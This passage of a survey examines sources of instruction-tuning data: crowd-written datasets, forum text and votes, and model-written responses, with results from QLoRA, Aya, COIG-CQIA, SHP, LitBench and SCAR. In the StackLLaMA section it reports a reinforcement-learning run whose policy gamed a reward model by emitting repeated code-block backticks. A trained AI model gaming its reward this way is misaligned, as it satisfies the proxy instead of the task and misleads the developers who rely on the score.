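| None (base model) | – | – | 46.9% |

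Guanaco, trained on the smallest of the eight datasets, leads the chat test by 21 points, well outside the margin of error of about five. On MMLU it scores slightly below the base model before fine-tuning and five points below FLAN v2, which comes last in chat. The pattern is the same at 65 billion parameters, where Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's chat score and 62.2% on MMLU, while FLAN v2 reached 48.4% and 63.9%. *QLoRA* concludes that a dataset's suitability for the test matters more than its size. FLAN v2 resembles MMLU, and OpenAssistant resembles a chat.

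The amount of data used in training varied less than the dataset sizes in the table suggest. No 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 160,000 examples, so about 99% of FLAN v2 went unused. Guanaco still trained on about 30,000 examples, counting repeats, which was far fewer than most of the other models.

Response length is a more serious complication. The researchers cut most datasets' responses at 128 tokens but let OpenAssistant's conversations run to 512, and a judge may prefer longer answers. Length can't fully explain the result, because they allowed LongForm's responses 1,024 tokens and it came sixth. Crowd-sourcing can't explain the result by itself either. HH-RLHF also depends on crowd workers, who chose between replies that a model had written, and it finished 28 points behind Guanaco. It also mixes conversations about harmful requests with helpful ones, which makes it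 a less natural source for a chat assistant.

Human raters who compared answers to the same 80 prompts also ranked the largest Guanaco second only to GPT-4, which it was expected to beat about 30% of the time. Their ratings were noisy. They put the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco above the 13-billion one and level with the 33-billion one, and the *QLoRA* researchers disagreed with each other about many answers when they compared Guanaco with ChatGPT.

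Guanaco had learned an assistant's manner more reliably than its accuracy. Asked to factorise 1833, it answered "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", called the number prime, and then gave a list of factors that multiply to 306. (The correct answer is 3 × 13 × 47. The correction printed in *QLoRA* is wrong too.)

### One company's staff, and speakers of 65 languages

Databricks had its own employees write the training data for the second version of Dolly. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the first version was trained on ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to build competing models. Employees wrote for eight categories of task, such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions, and could not copy from any website except Wikipedia. Halfway through, Databricks also let them answer one another's questions, provided they rephrased the question and could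 be expected to answer it correctly.

Close to 5,000 people in 40 countries contributed, but Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that they were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". He thought this was acceptable for a model that businesses would use. According to Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card*, the model was not state of the art, though the company found it surprisingly good at following instructions.

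The research lab Cohere For AI organised the Aya project. Over about a year, 2,997 people from 119 countries registered, and the project published 204,114 pairs of prompts and responses. Contributors wrote about two-thirds of these from scratch and produced the rest by editing existing examples. The organisers wanted original writing because machine translation of English datasets introduces errors and often misses cultural context.

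A crowd that covers many languages can have very few contributors in some of them. In Aya, the median language had 15 contributors. In twelve languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. The Zulu data is therefore one author's work rather than a crowd's, and it lacks the single agreed standard that would make it curated. Malagasy has 14,597 examples, while Kurdish has 79. English had 130 contributors, but it was a second language for 95 of them.

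Open recruitment also let in contributions from people who misunderstood the task. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic that used a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the response. A base model can already continue text without further training.

It is hard to tell how much the volunteers' work improved a model. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model partly on it. People comparing answers in seven languages preferred its answers 75% of the time to those of mT0x, a model fine-tuned on templated research data in the same 101 languages. But the volunteers' 199,500 usable examples were only about 0.1% of a training mixture of 203 million, most of which came from filling templates with existing research data. The mixture also included 6.8 million examples with model-written answers. However, 56%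 of the volunteers' examples were in languages with few other resources, compared with 14% of the largest set in the mixture.

### One voice from many writers

Meta's skilled annotators differed widely in style, so thousands of volunteers should differ even more. OpenAssistant's organisers used written guidelines and ranking to reduce this variation. They told people answering as the assistant to be polite, friendly and concise, to organise longer answers with paragraphs and lists, to warn users about medical or legal risks, and to keep the assistant's style and tone consistent. They asked rankers to prefer replies that followed the guidelines better, putting accuracy and helpfulness first. A developer who trains only on top-ranked replies therefore uses text that was written to the guidelines and then selected for following them.

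This answer is good in principle. Ranking affects only the replies, so it could combine the crowd's varied requests with a fairly uniform style, which LIMA's researchers also wanted. Kilcher and colleagues say their models followed the guidelines to a high degree, but they give no measurements. Choosing the better of two replies is also a weak filter, because it cannot produce a tone that neither writer used. This defence does not apply to Dolly, which had no ranking step and deliberately short guidelines.

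Volunteers respond to rules and rewards, though not always in the intended way. Halfway through the Aya project, the organisers added a score based on how other contributors rated a person's work, and they urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Responses became noticeably longer. Editing someone else's example lengthened the response by 25% on average, and reviewers tended to approve of longer examples, with a correlation of 0.27. OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for concise replies and told rankers to ignore length, but the page for writing replies displayed a progress bar to encourage longer ones. Such details may shape the volunteers' common style as much as any written standard does.

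Narrowing the range of styles also has a drawback. If OpenAssistant's models really did sound less robotic, it was probably because many people wrote the replies in their own style, and every step towards uniformity removes some of that variety.

### Text that the workers did not write

All of these arguments depend on people having written the text. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In June 2023, they paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They then ran the 46 distinct summaries through a classifier they had trained to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones workers wrote before ChatGPT existed. It labelled 21 (46%) as probably synthetic, and 15 (33%) when they used a much stricter threshold.

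The sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%. The classifier seems sound. The researchers recorded keystrokes, and the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything. However, the task was unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, because workers could simply paste in the instructions.

A larger follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found a similar rate on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. The researchers gave the task to 168 workers and estimated that about a third of the summaries were synthetic. They then divided another 720 workers among nine conditions to test ways of reducing the rate. It was 27.6% with no restrictions and 24.0% when they directly asked workers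 not to use language models. It fell to about 16% when they made the same request and also either showed the abstract as an image or disabled copy and paste. Of 31 workers whom the researchers caught by other signs, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 later admitted using a language model.

The remedies also led workers to keep fewer of the abstracts' essential keywords. Summaries that the classifier labelled as synthetic kept 40% of these keywords, against 31% for those it labelled as human. Even among the summaries labelled as human, those by workers whom the researchers had directly asked to avoid language models kept fewer. But the synthetic summaries were much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity against 27.1% for the human ones, so a developer who tolerates the use of language models to get better answers loses the variety that was the reason for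 hiring a crowd.

These rates are from mid-2023, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to go out of date quickly. Tools that could read images or summarise selected text without copying it were already appearing, and they would get around both obstacles the researchers had tested.

OpenAssistant and Dolly both collected text after ChatGPT's release, and both forbade contributors to use it. OpenAssistant's moderators banned people who posted ChatGPT's answers and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of this text probably remains. The dataset also contains 8,576 messages labelled as synthetic. Volunteers and salaried employees have less to gain from copying ChatGPT's answers than workers paid by the task, though points and leaderboards also reward speed. Nobody has measured how much of either dataset came from ChatGPT.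 If the share is substantial, part of any consistent style a model learns from them came from ChatGPT too.

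## Text and votes taken from public forums

Public forums are an attractive source of training data because the questions come from people who wanted to know the answer, and the replies often come from people who know the subject well. Readers have also voted on the replies, so developers get preference data without hiring labellers. Text posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has the further advantage that it cannot contain ChatGPT's answers.

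The programming site Stack Overflow sells its archive of more than 58 million questions and answers as training data. It reports that the base model MPT-30B gave "perfect" answers to 31.52% of test questions after fine-tuning on the site's data, compared with 14.13% after general instruction tuning. Stack Overflow ran this test itself and took some of the 1,000 questions from Stack Exchange, the family of sites to which it belongs, so a model trained on one of those sites had an advantage.

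However, forum users write for one another. They refer to pictures, make jokes and vote for what they enjoy. A model can learn these habits along with the expertise unless developers select against them.

### From thread to training example

A thread has a title, an opening post and a string of replies, while a training example needs one prompt and one response that makes sense on its own. *COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how threads were converted for a Chinese dataset inspired by LIMA. The dataset has 45,173 examples from 18 sources, which include encyclopedias, exam papers and older research datasets. Just under a third (14,175) come from forums and social media.

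The heaviest filtering was on Zhihu, a general question-and-answer site that does not review its answers. The researchers began with 10 million answers and kept the 2 million that had more than 50 upvotes. A filter for sensitive or harmful keywords cut these to 100,000. GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 10, and about 8,000 scored above 8. Human annotators chose the best 5,600, although the paper's inventory lists 8,837 Zhihu examples.

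The vote threshold selected for the writing style that Zhihu's readers like, while the keyword filter largely did not select for style. GPT-4's grades probably moved the selection towards the style of a chatbot, since language models tend to give higher grades to text that resembles their own. Human reviewers judged level of detail, usefulness, logic and harmlessness, along with professionalism and objectivity, which concern tone as much as content. They could also edit an example to make the response fit its prompt.

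On other sites, the researchers had to supply the prompts. Douban's users post reviews of books, films and television series without being asked a question, so Liang and colleagues wrote templates that request a synopsis, a review or a recommendation. For synopses and reviews, they used what people had posted as the response. This made the prompts more uniform but kept the reviewers' voices in the responses. They also took posts of 500 to 2,000 characters from Xiaohongshu, where people share travel experiences and product tips, and dropped any that addressed another user or mentioned an image. These rules make the posts easier to read on their own but do not remove the expressive style that the site is well known for in China.

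The researchers checked 100 finished examples by hand and accepted 95% to 99% of them on each of four criteria, including correctness. They rejected responses mostly for lacking detail, which they considered natural in text that people wrote for each other.

### A separate model for each source

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on one source at a time. Their base models were Qwen2-7B, which handles Chinese well, and LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta did not design for Chinese. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to about 200 questions from Belle-Eval, a Chinese test of open-ended tasks. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for the main community sources and for the whole dataset.

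| Training source | Examples | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba (trick questions) | 240 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Zhihu (general questions) | 8,837 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| SegmentFault (programming) | 458 | 58.6 | 24.3 |
| Douban (books and films) | 3,132 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Xiaohongshu (daily life) | 1,508 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| wikiHow (how-to articles) | 1,876 | 30.2 | 18.6 |
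| All 18 sources | 45,173 | 68.7 | 41.9 |

Qwen2-7B scored lower after tuning on Douban, Xiaohongshu or wikiHow than it did untuned, although the researchers write that all the tuned models improved significantly. LLaMA-2-13B, which could barely answer the questions before tuning, did improve significantly. With so few questions, chance might account for much of Qwen2-7B's seven-point drop with Douban, but it is unlikely to explain the drops of 17 and 23 points with the other two datasets.

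Training on Xiaohongshu lowered Qwen2-7B's score for classification from 46.0 to 12.5 and for rewriting from 53.5 to 12.0, but raised its score for mathematics from 46.2 to 71.4. Posts about holidays and shopping are unlikely to teach mathematics, so the training probably changed mainly how the model answered. A classification question usually needs a short answer in a set format, and a model that replies in the style of a social media post will fail it even if it could otherwise answer correctly. The scores fit this explanation but cannot confirm it.

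The model trained on wikiHow's moderated articles had the same problem even though the writing was well edited, scoring 1.0 for classification and 5.0 for rewriting. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in wikiHow's "how to" prompts, and LIMA gives the same explanation for wikiHow's poor showing in its own comparison. A forum's subject also doesn't predict what a model will gain from it. Training on SegmentFault, a programming forum, left Qwen2-7B's programming score almost unchanged (65.7, against 67.1 untuned) but raised its rewriting score by 21 points.

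The sources differ in size as well as content, which weakens the comparison. Each model trained for five passes over its data in batches of 128, or about ten parameter updates for Ruozhiba and 350 for Zhihu. Longer training on a narrow kind of text could partly explain some of the low scores. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because Zhihu had by far the most training of the six community sources and came second.

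Tuning reduced performance in a way that open-ended questions do not measure. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2-7B's score fell from 83.2 to 76.9 after training on the full dataset. Training on five other Chinese instruction datasets also lowered the score, to between 69.5 and 78.7.

### The Ruozhiba puzzle

Ruozhiba, one of the smallest and strangest sources, was by far the best. Its name means "moron forum", and it is part of Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese network of message boards. Its users post questions that sound reasonable but contain a trap. One user points out that if an operation succeeds half the time, two in a row will succeed only a quarter of the time, and asks whether performing half the operation would guarantee success. Another asks why the police do not make arrests inside prisons, since prisons are full of criminals.

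Liang and colleagues attribute the result to these questions, arguing that the traps, jokes and riddles train a model in multi-step reasoning and improve its understanding of Chinese. If they are right, developers have been wrong to overlook odd and humorous text.

The appendix to their paper suggests another explanation. The researchers took Ruozhiba's 500 most upvoted threads, used the titles as prompts, and discarded any that were toxic, unanswerable or not really questions. Human evaluators identified the trap in each remaining question and then prompted GPT-4 until it gave a correct answer. GPT-4 therefore wrote all 240 responses, although a summary table in the paper classes the whole dataset as human-generated. The model learned to write like GPT-4, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, judged its output.

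Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly*, tested whether the questions themselves help. They used GPT-4 to derive eight rules from the 240 examples, such as "Counterintuitive Thinking" and "Exaggerating Everyday Phenomena". They then used GPT-4 to rewrite about 13,000 multiple-choice questions from the training set of MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, according to each rule, keeping the answer options and correct answers the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the original questions and on each of the eight rewritten sets.

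The model trained on the originals scored 66.27% on MMLU's test questions. The best model trained on a rewritten set, which used puns and buzzwords, scored 66.28%, and none of the others did better than the originals. Scores on individual subjects changed more. One rule raised the score for global facts by about 5%, and another lowered the score for econometrics by 6.14%. But the econometrics drop amounts to seven questions out of 114, and with eight rules and 57 subjects, a few changes of that size would occur by chance.

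Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have inflated Ruozhiba's original score by favouring answers from a GPT model. They say Ruozhiba was the only source for which Liang and colleagues used GPT to filter data and write answers. GPT-4 in fact filtered the Zhihu answers too, but Ruozhiba was the only forum source whose answers it wrote.

Their experiment is good evidence that silly questions are not a generally reliable kind of training data, but it does not repeat the original experiment. It started from an instruction-tuned model and measured knowledge instead of open-ended answers. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's rewrites mostly changed the wording and failed to capture the wit of the originals. Good trick questions are rare even on the forum. For *RuozhiBench*, a test of logical traps, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 86,000 Ruozhiba entries. About 8,000 were phrased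 as questions, of which they kept 677 after removing those that were potentially harmful, depended on Chinese culture or did not work in English translation.

Judge bias cannot explain Ruozhiba's lead on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test that needs no GPT judge. Liang and colleagues also trained another base model, Yi-6B, on each of thirteen sources separately and ran this test on the results. Ruozhiba came first with 81.3, and Zhihu scored 75.8. However, the researchers gave no score for the untuned Yi-6B. The Ruozhiba model had only about ten updates, so it may have come first because it stayed closest to a base model that was already good at the test.

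GPT-4's answers probably account for much of Ruozhiba's score of 83.5, but nobody has measured how much. Neither group tested this directly by having GPT-4 answer 240 ordinary Zhihu questions. The score is not evidence that forum users' replies make good training data, because the training set contained none of those replies.

### Reddit votes and posting time

Votes can train a reward model even when the comments people voted on are unsuitable as examples of how an assistant should write. In 2023, researchers at Stanford released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 comparisons, each between two Reddit comments on the same post. They chose posts from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where people ask questions and value helpful answers, on subjects from baking to legal advice.

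A Reddit comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers include a pair only when the later comment has the higher score, and they label that comment as the preferred response. Suppose one person answers the question about bread dough at nine in the morning and ends with a score of 40, while another answers at noon and ends with 60. The pair enters the dataset with the noon comment as the preferred response. If the scores were reversed, the researchers would leave the pair out, because the morning comment's lead might only reflect its head start.

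Stanford's list of selection criteria states this rule backwards, requiring the winner to be written "no later than" the loser, although the explanation and the data fields on the same page make the intended rule clear. *Data Checklist*, a 2024 paper on testing datasets, repeats the mistake in its description of SHP. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the reversed rule would collect exactly the pairs that posting time distorts.

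Under the correct rule, the first comment on a post can never be the preferred one, however good it is, because a comment can only be preferred over an earlier one. Prompt, accurate answers that stay at the top therefore appear in the data only as the rejected comment or not at all. The rule also cannot correct for herding. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a high score attracts more votes, so the labels may differ from the choices people would make independently.

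Comment length also affects the labels. *Data Checklist* (2024) measured how much a model could learn from the relative lengths of two comments about which one was preferred. Length carried some information that the rest of the text did not, but the text was still informative when the lengths were equal. SHP therefore reflects more than a preference for long comments, though a reward model trained on it can learn that preference.

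The strongest model that Stanford trained on the data predicted the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 80% across the subreddits. The researchers warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars. Differences in vocabulary must explain some of this poor performance, but it also suggests that the votes do not measure the same kind of helpfulness in every subreddit.

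The preferred comment is also not necessarily the more accurate one, and most comments cite no sources. The researchers name r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators are strict and expect citations. However, it supplied only 3,541 comparisons, less than 1% of the total. A reward model trained on all of SHP would learn little from r/AskHistorians' standards unless a developer gave the forum's comparisons extra weight.

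Developers can also improve the labels by using the scores more carefully. The Stanford researchers trained a second model on the cooking subreddit, using only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from each post. It predicted most test pairs better than a model trained on all the pairs. *VPO* (2024), a method for training directly on preferences, keeps the narrow wins but uses the two scores to calculate how strong each preference should be, so a lead of 60 to 58 can count for less than one of 60 to 3.

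SHP is still used. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on data from four of its subreddits, which cover academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

### Code blocks in StackLLaMA

In 2023, Hugging Face used votes to train a complete assistant, StackLLaMA. The model started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and learned almost entirely from Stack Exchange. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes three stages. Developers first continued next-token training on questions and answers from the sites, computing the loss on both. They then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers, treating the higher-scored answer as better, and finally used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

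*StackExchange Paired*, the dataset behind the project, includes at most ten pairs from any question so that popular questions do not dominate. Its preparation does not correct for posting time. If the Stanford researchers are right, some of its labels therefore reflect which answer was posted first rather than which was better.

The reward model also learned to favor code formatting itself, because answers with code usually rank higher on Stack Exchange. *StackLlama*, Hugging Face's guide to the project, reports that the reward sometimes jumped suddenly during reinforcement learning. When the developers looked at the assistant's output, they found mostly repeated sets of three backticks, which mark the start or end of a code block. This happened rarely, and the penalty for drifting from the original model usually prevents it. But a weaker form of the same preference, such as adding code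 to an answer that doesn't need any, would be much harder to notice.

Hugging Face's *Llama-se-rl-peft*, the documentation for the finished model, says the model is meant to produce answers that would be "highly rated" on Stack Exchange. It warns that the model may copy answers word for word and that it retains the biases of the people who wrote them. In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey, most respondents were men who described themselves as White or European, and most were aged 25 to 34.

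### Which stories win on Reddit

Votes might be more useful for fiction than for technical questions, because a story has no correct answer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, the forum that supplied 150 of LIMA's examples. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs.

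The researchers adopted SHP's rule that the winning story must have been posted after the losing one, and they required a clear difference in votes. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes. The winner was longer in 65.25% of the remaining pairs. They grouped these pairs by difference in length and removed some until winners were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts. After that, a reward model could not do well by always choosing the longer story.

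To test these corrections, Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on less carefully filtered data. Without the posting-time rule, its accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. With the rule but without the length correction, it reached 70% on 1.03 million pairs and strongly preferred longer stories. Training on the fully corrected set gave better results than either, with a fraction of the data. The comparison somewhat favours the corrected set, because the researchers had filtered the test set in the same way, but it still shows that a model trained on uncorrected votes learns to reward length.

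The best reward model trained on the corrected pairs agreed with Reddit's votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models tested as judges in 2025, agreed 73% of the time without training on the pairs. When a trained reward model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72%.

The reward model partly learned the taste of one forum. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but grammatical mistakes did not generally set them apart. LIMA's researchers had also noticed this preference for entertainment, which may suit a developer building a storytelling model. A developer who wanted quiet, serious fiction would have to select for it, because the votes would often favour more entertaining stories.

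Fein and colleagues also tested whether these preferences extend beyond Reddit. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain, who didn't see the scores, preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model generalises, but the result is modest given that the workers were comparing the top and bottom of 64 stories.

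Newer reward models still use these votes. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains models to write out a judgment instead of just giving a score, includes LitBench's training pairs in its data and uses the test pairs as one of its seven benchmarks. The two sets contain different stories, but their votes come from the same forum, so a high score on that benchmark partly reflects how well a model has learned what r/WritingPrompts users enjoy.

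## Responses in one consistent style, written by a model

LIMA's researchers tried to write their own answers in one tone, and Meta found that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another. A chatbot keeps much the same style however many answers a developer requests. If a base model mainly needs consistent examples, a chatbot can supply them more cheaply than experts can, and it matters little that no person wrote them. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) makes the strongest case for this view.

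### Form and surprisal

Li and colleagues divide style into two parts. Linguistic form covers features that have little to do with a response's subject, such as layout, punctuation, sentence length and the choice of function words ("the", "of", "because"). Instructional surprisal is how unexpected a response is, given its prompt. Most people asked why bread dough rises would start with yeast, so an answer that started with the history of ovens would have higher surprisal. The researchers measure surprisal with perplexity:

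$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $N$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $P$ is the probability that a language model (Llama-3-8B in this study) gives to each token $w_i$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The formula averages the ordinary training loss over the response's tokens and undoes the logarithm. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfectly predictable response has a perplexity of 1.

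A dataset is consistent in this sense if its responses vary little on these measures. A set of very surprising answers could be consistent if they were all about equally surprising.

Surprisal depends mostly on content, so it is odd to call it style. Solving a programming problem with an obscure library, for example, raises the answer's perplexity without changing its tone or layout. In the researchers' regression on LIMA's responses, features of meaning were on average about five times as important as features of form for predicting perplexity. Some of the benefit they credit to consistent style may therefore come from conventional content.

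### Human, reworded and fresh answers

For each prompt in their main experiment, Li and colleagues took a human answer and had a chat model write two more. One was a reworded answer, which kept the content of the human answer but used the model's own wording. The other was a fresh answer, written from the prompt alone. Rewording should make the form more consistent and leave the surprisal roughly as it was, while writing afresh should make both more consistent.

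One prompt is a question about why FIFA, football's governing body, opposes instant replay. The human answer lists some considerations and quotes FIFA's president. GPT-3.5's rewording of that answer puts the same considerations in smooth, connected prose. The model's fresh answer gives other reasons, such as disruption to the flow of the game.

People still wrote the prompts, which came from LIMA and from programming questions on Stack Exchange. Rewording an answer sometimes changed its perplexity considerably, so for the main comparison the researchers kept only the prompts whose reworded answer had a perplexity close to that of the human answer. This left 407 prompts from LIMA and 944 from Stack Exchange. They also report results for the full sets of 1,000 LIMA prompts and 10,000 Stack Exchange prompts.

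They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the LIMA responses, and they fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a base model for programming, on the Stack Exchange responses. In the table, the code columns give the percentage of problems that the tuned model solved on its first try, averaged over four programming languages. The LIMA columns give the percentage of the tuned model's answers that a judge model, Llama-3-70B, preferred to GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

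| Training responses | Code, 944 prompts | Code, 10,000 prompts | LIMA, 407 prompts | LIMA, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.56 | 31.65 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Reworded by GPT-3.5 | 29.82 | 31.66 | 3.64 | 4.07 |
| Fresh from GPT-3.5 | 31.00 | 35.11 | 5.67 | 7.15 |
| Fresh from Llama-2-13B | 26.42 | 25.13 | 6.22 | 6.80 |

GPT-3.5's fresh answers produced better models than the human answers in every column. Higher quality probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 Turbo rated samples of both about equally helpful and correct. The fresh answers were much more consistent, even than the human answers that LIMA's researchers had carefully selected and edited. For example, the standard deviation of sentence length was 49 words across LIMA's human answers and 17 across GPT-3.5's fresh ones. This is the best evidence that a model can write in a consistent style more easily than experts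 can.

The effect of rewording alone is less certain. It raised the code score by more than three points with 944 prompts but had no effect with 10,000. Training on the small set of human answers seems to have damaged the model. CodeLlama-7B scored 23.5% on the Python test after training on the 944 human answers, compared with about 30% on a public leaderboard before any tuning. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small number of examples. Rewording may have helped mostly by limiting this damage. In the small set, using fresh answers instead of reworded ones raised the Python score from 28.6% to 33.0% but barely changed the average for the other three languages.

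### Better learning or a satisfied judge

Llama-2-13B was the weakest of the three models that wrote answers, and GPT-4 Turbo rated its fresh answers below the human ones in both domains. Yet training on them more than tripled the judged win rate, from 1.93% to 6.22%, which was higher than the rate for GPT-3.5's much better answers. The code score did not improve with 944 prompts, and with all 10,000 it was more than six points lower than with human answers.

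Li and colleagues treat the code result as an exception caused by poor data. A sceptic would say that the judge scored answers highly for a familiar chatbot manner despite their errors, whereas running a program exposes its errors. The judge was also a Llama chat model, so it may have favoured prose like that of other Llama models. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because Llama-2-13B's code answers fell much further below the human standard than its general answers did, and the drop in quality may have been too large for consistency to make up for. Its code answers scored 2.09 for helpfulness, against 3.34 for the human answers. On LIMA's prompts, the scores were 3.66 and 4.32.

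Judge models seem to give higher scores to standardised prose. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared real IMDb film reviews with reviews by an instruction-tuned Llama model. The model's reviews had far fewer distinct openings, and almost all were so plainly positive or negative that a simple classifier could sort them nearly perfectly. A judge model still gave them higher quality scores than the real reviews. A higher win rate after training on model-written text is therefore weak evidence that the tuned model has learned anything beyond a style.

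GPT-3.5's results on code are harder to dismiss because they didn't depend on a judge. With 10,000 prompts, training on answers newly written by GPT-3.5 raised the first-try score by 3.5 points over training on human answers of similar rated quality. But the answers differed in content as well as form. GPT-3.5 tended to give straightforward solutions with few external libraries, while Stack Exchange users used unusual syntax and niche packages and included links. The tests mostly require short, working programs, so conventional solutions may have been better preparation.

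### Selecting the most consistent examples

Li and colleagues also built a tool, SCAR, that picks consistent examples out of an existing dataset. It is a small neural network that gives each response a score $R$. They trained it on prompts with a fresh answer $d$, a reworded answer $r$ and a human answer $h$, using the loss

$$L = \sum_{(a,b)} \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha - R(x,a) + R(x,b)\bigr)$$

where the pairs $(a,b)$ are $(d,r)$, $(r,h)$ and $(d,h)$. The loss for a pair is zero only if $a$ outscores $b$ by at least the margin $\alpha$. Suppose the margin is 1, the fresh answer scores 2.0 and the reworded one scores 1.6. The loss for that pair is 0.6, and training pushes the two scores apart until it disappears. An extra term in the loss encourages the network to represent form and surprisal separately.

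A pair counts only if GPT-3.5 has rated both answers above a quality threshold. When the researchers trained the network on Llama-2-13B's answers without this threshold, it tended to select examples that were consistent but wrong or unhelpful.

Consistency is a property of a whole set, but SCAR scores one response at a time. Its network learns to rank GPT-3.5's writing above people's, so the human answers it selects are presumably the ones that read most like a chatbot's. SCAR can choose 1,000 examples from 10,000 in under two minutes on one graphics card.

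The method helped only slightly on human-written data. Training on the highest-scoring half of 20,000 Stack Exchange answers gave a first-try pass rate of 31.7%, against 31.5% for the whole set and 30.3% for a random half. With 10,000 examples from Dolly, using the top tenth raised the judged win rate from 2.34% to 2.67%. Selection helped much more with a mixture of GPT-3.5's responses from different sources, where the top tenth scored 6.61% and the full set 3.64%, but the longest tenth also scored 6.61%. The researchers reply that length is itself a strong sign of style, which is true, but it leaves little need for the rest of the method in this case.

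The paper's most quoted claim is that SCAR can match a full dataset with as little as 0.7% of it. This refers to training the base model OLMo-7B on 2,500 of the 320,000 examples in Tülu-v2, which is closer to 0.8%. The judged win rate was 4.08%, compared with 3.86% for the developers' own model trained on the full set. The two rates match, but both are very low. The researchers also don't report results for 2,500 randomly chosen examples, which would show how much the selection contributed.

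The model trained on less data also did worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where the score fell from 38.60% to 26.41%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers scored this test by matching text, so the model may have lost some marks for wording. They still rank it above the full-data model overall because they averaged its rank across five tests, so a twelve-point loss on one test counts no more than a gain of a fraction of a point on another. The case for small subsets is stronger in programming, where using 2,500 of 13,000 examples raised the average score of another model, StarCoder-15.5B, from 37.85 to 40.14.

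### Rewriting answers to a set format

Developers can have a model rewrite existing answers in one consistent style, which lets people choose the style without writing every response. Rewriting can also improve useful but badly written answers, which selection can only keep or discard. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) introduced one such method, ReAlign. The researchers defined 46 types of task and wrote a preferred format for each. An email, for example, should have a clear subject line, a formal greeting and a short introduction. A model such as ChatGPT then rewrote the answers to fit these formats, adding evidence from web searches for factual questions. The researchers left stories and poems unchanged because no standard format suits them.

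The clearest gains were in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. LLaMA-2-13B scored 46.77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, after training on the original solutions and 56.63% after training on the rewritten ones. Mistral-7B improved from 57.62% to 62.47%. The format called for an analysis, a list of steps, an explanation and a conclusion, and the average solution grew from 131 tokens to 328. The researchers report that step-by-step explanations without the format were not enough and that length was not the deciding factor. But the rewritten solutions also contained reasoning that the originals had left out, so the uniform style cannot explain all of the improvement.

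Rewriting also helped on general questions, though it changed the data much less. In No Robots, a Hugging Face dataset written by skilled annotators, rewriting substantially altered only 16% of the answers and left their average length at 212 tokens. Training on the rewritten set raised LLaMA-2-13B's judged win rate from 44.3% to 48.1%. With Alpaca, rewriting 5% of the answers produced two-thirds of the improvement from rewriting 30%.

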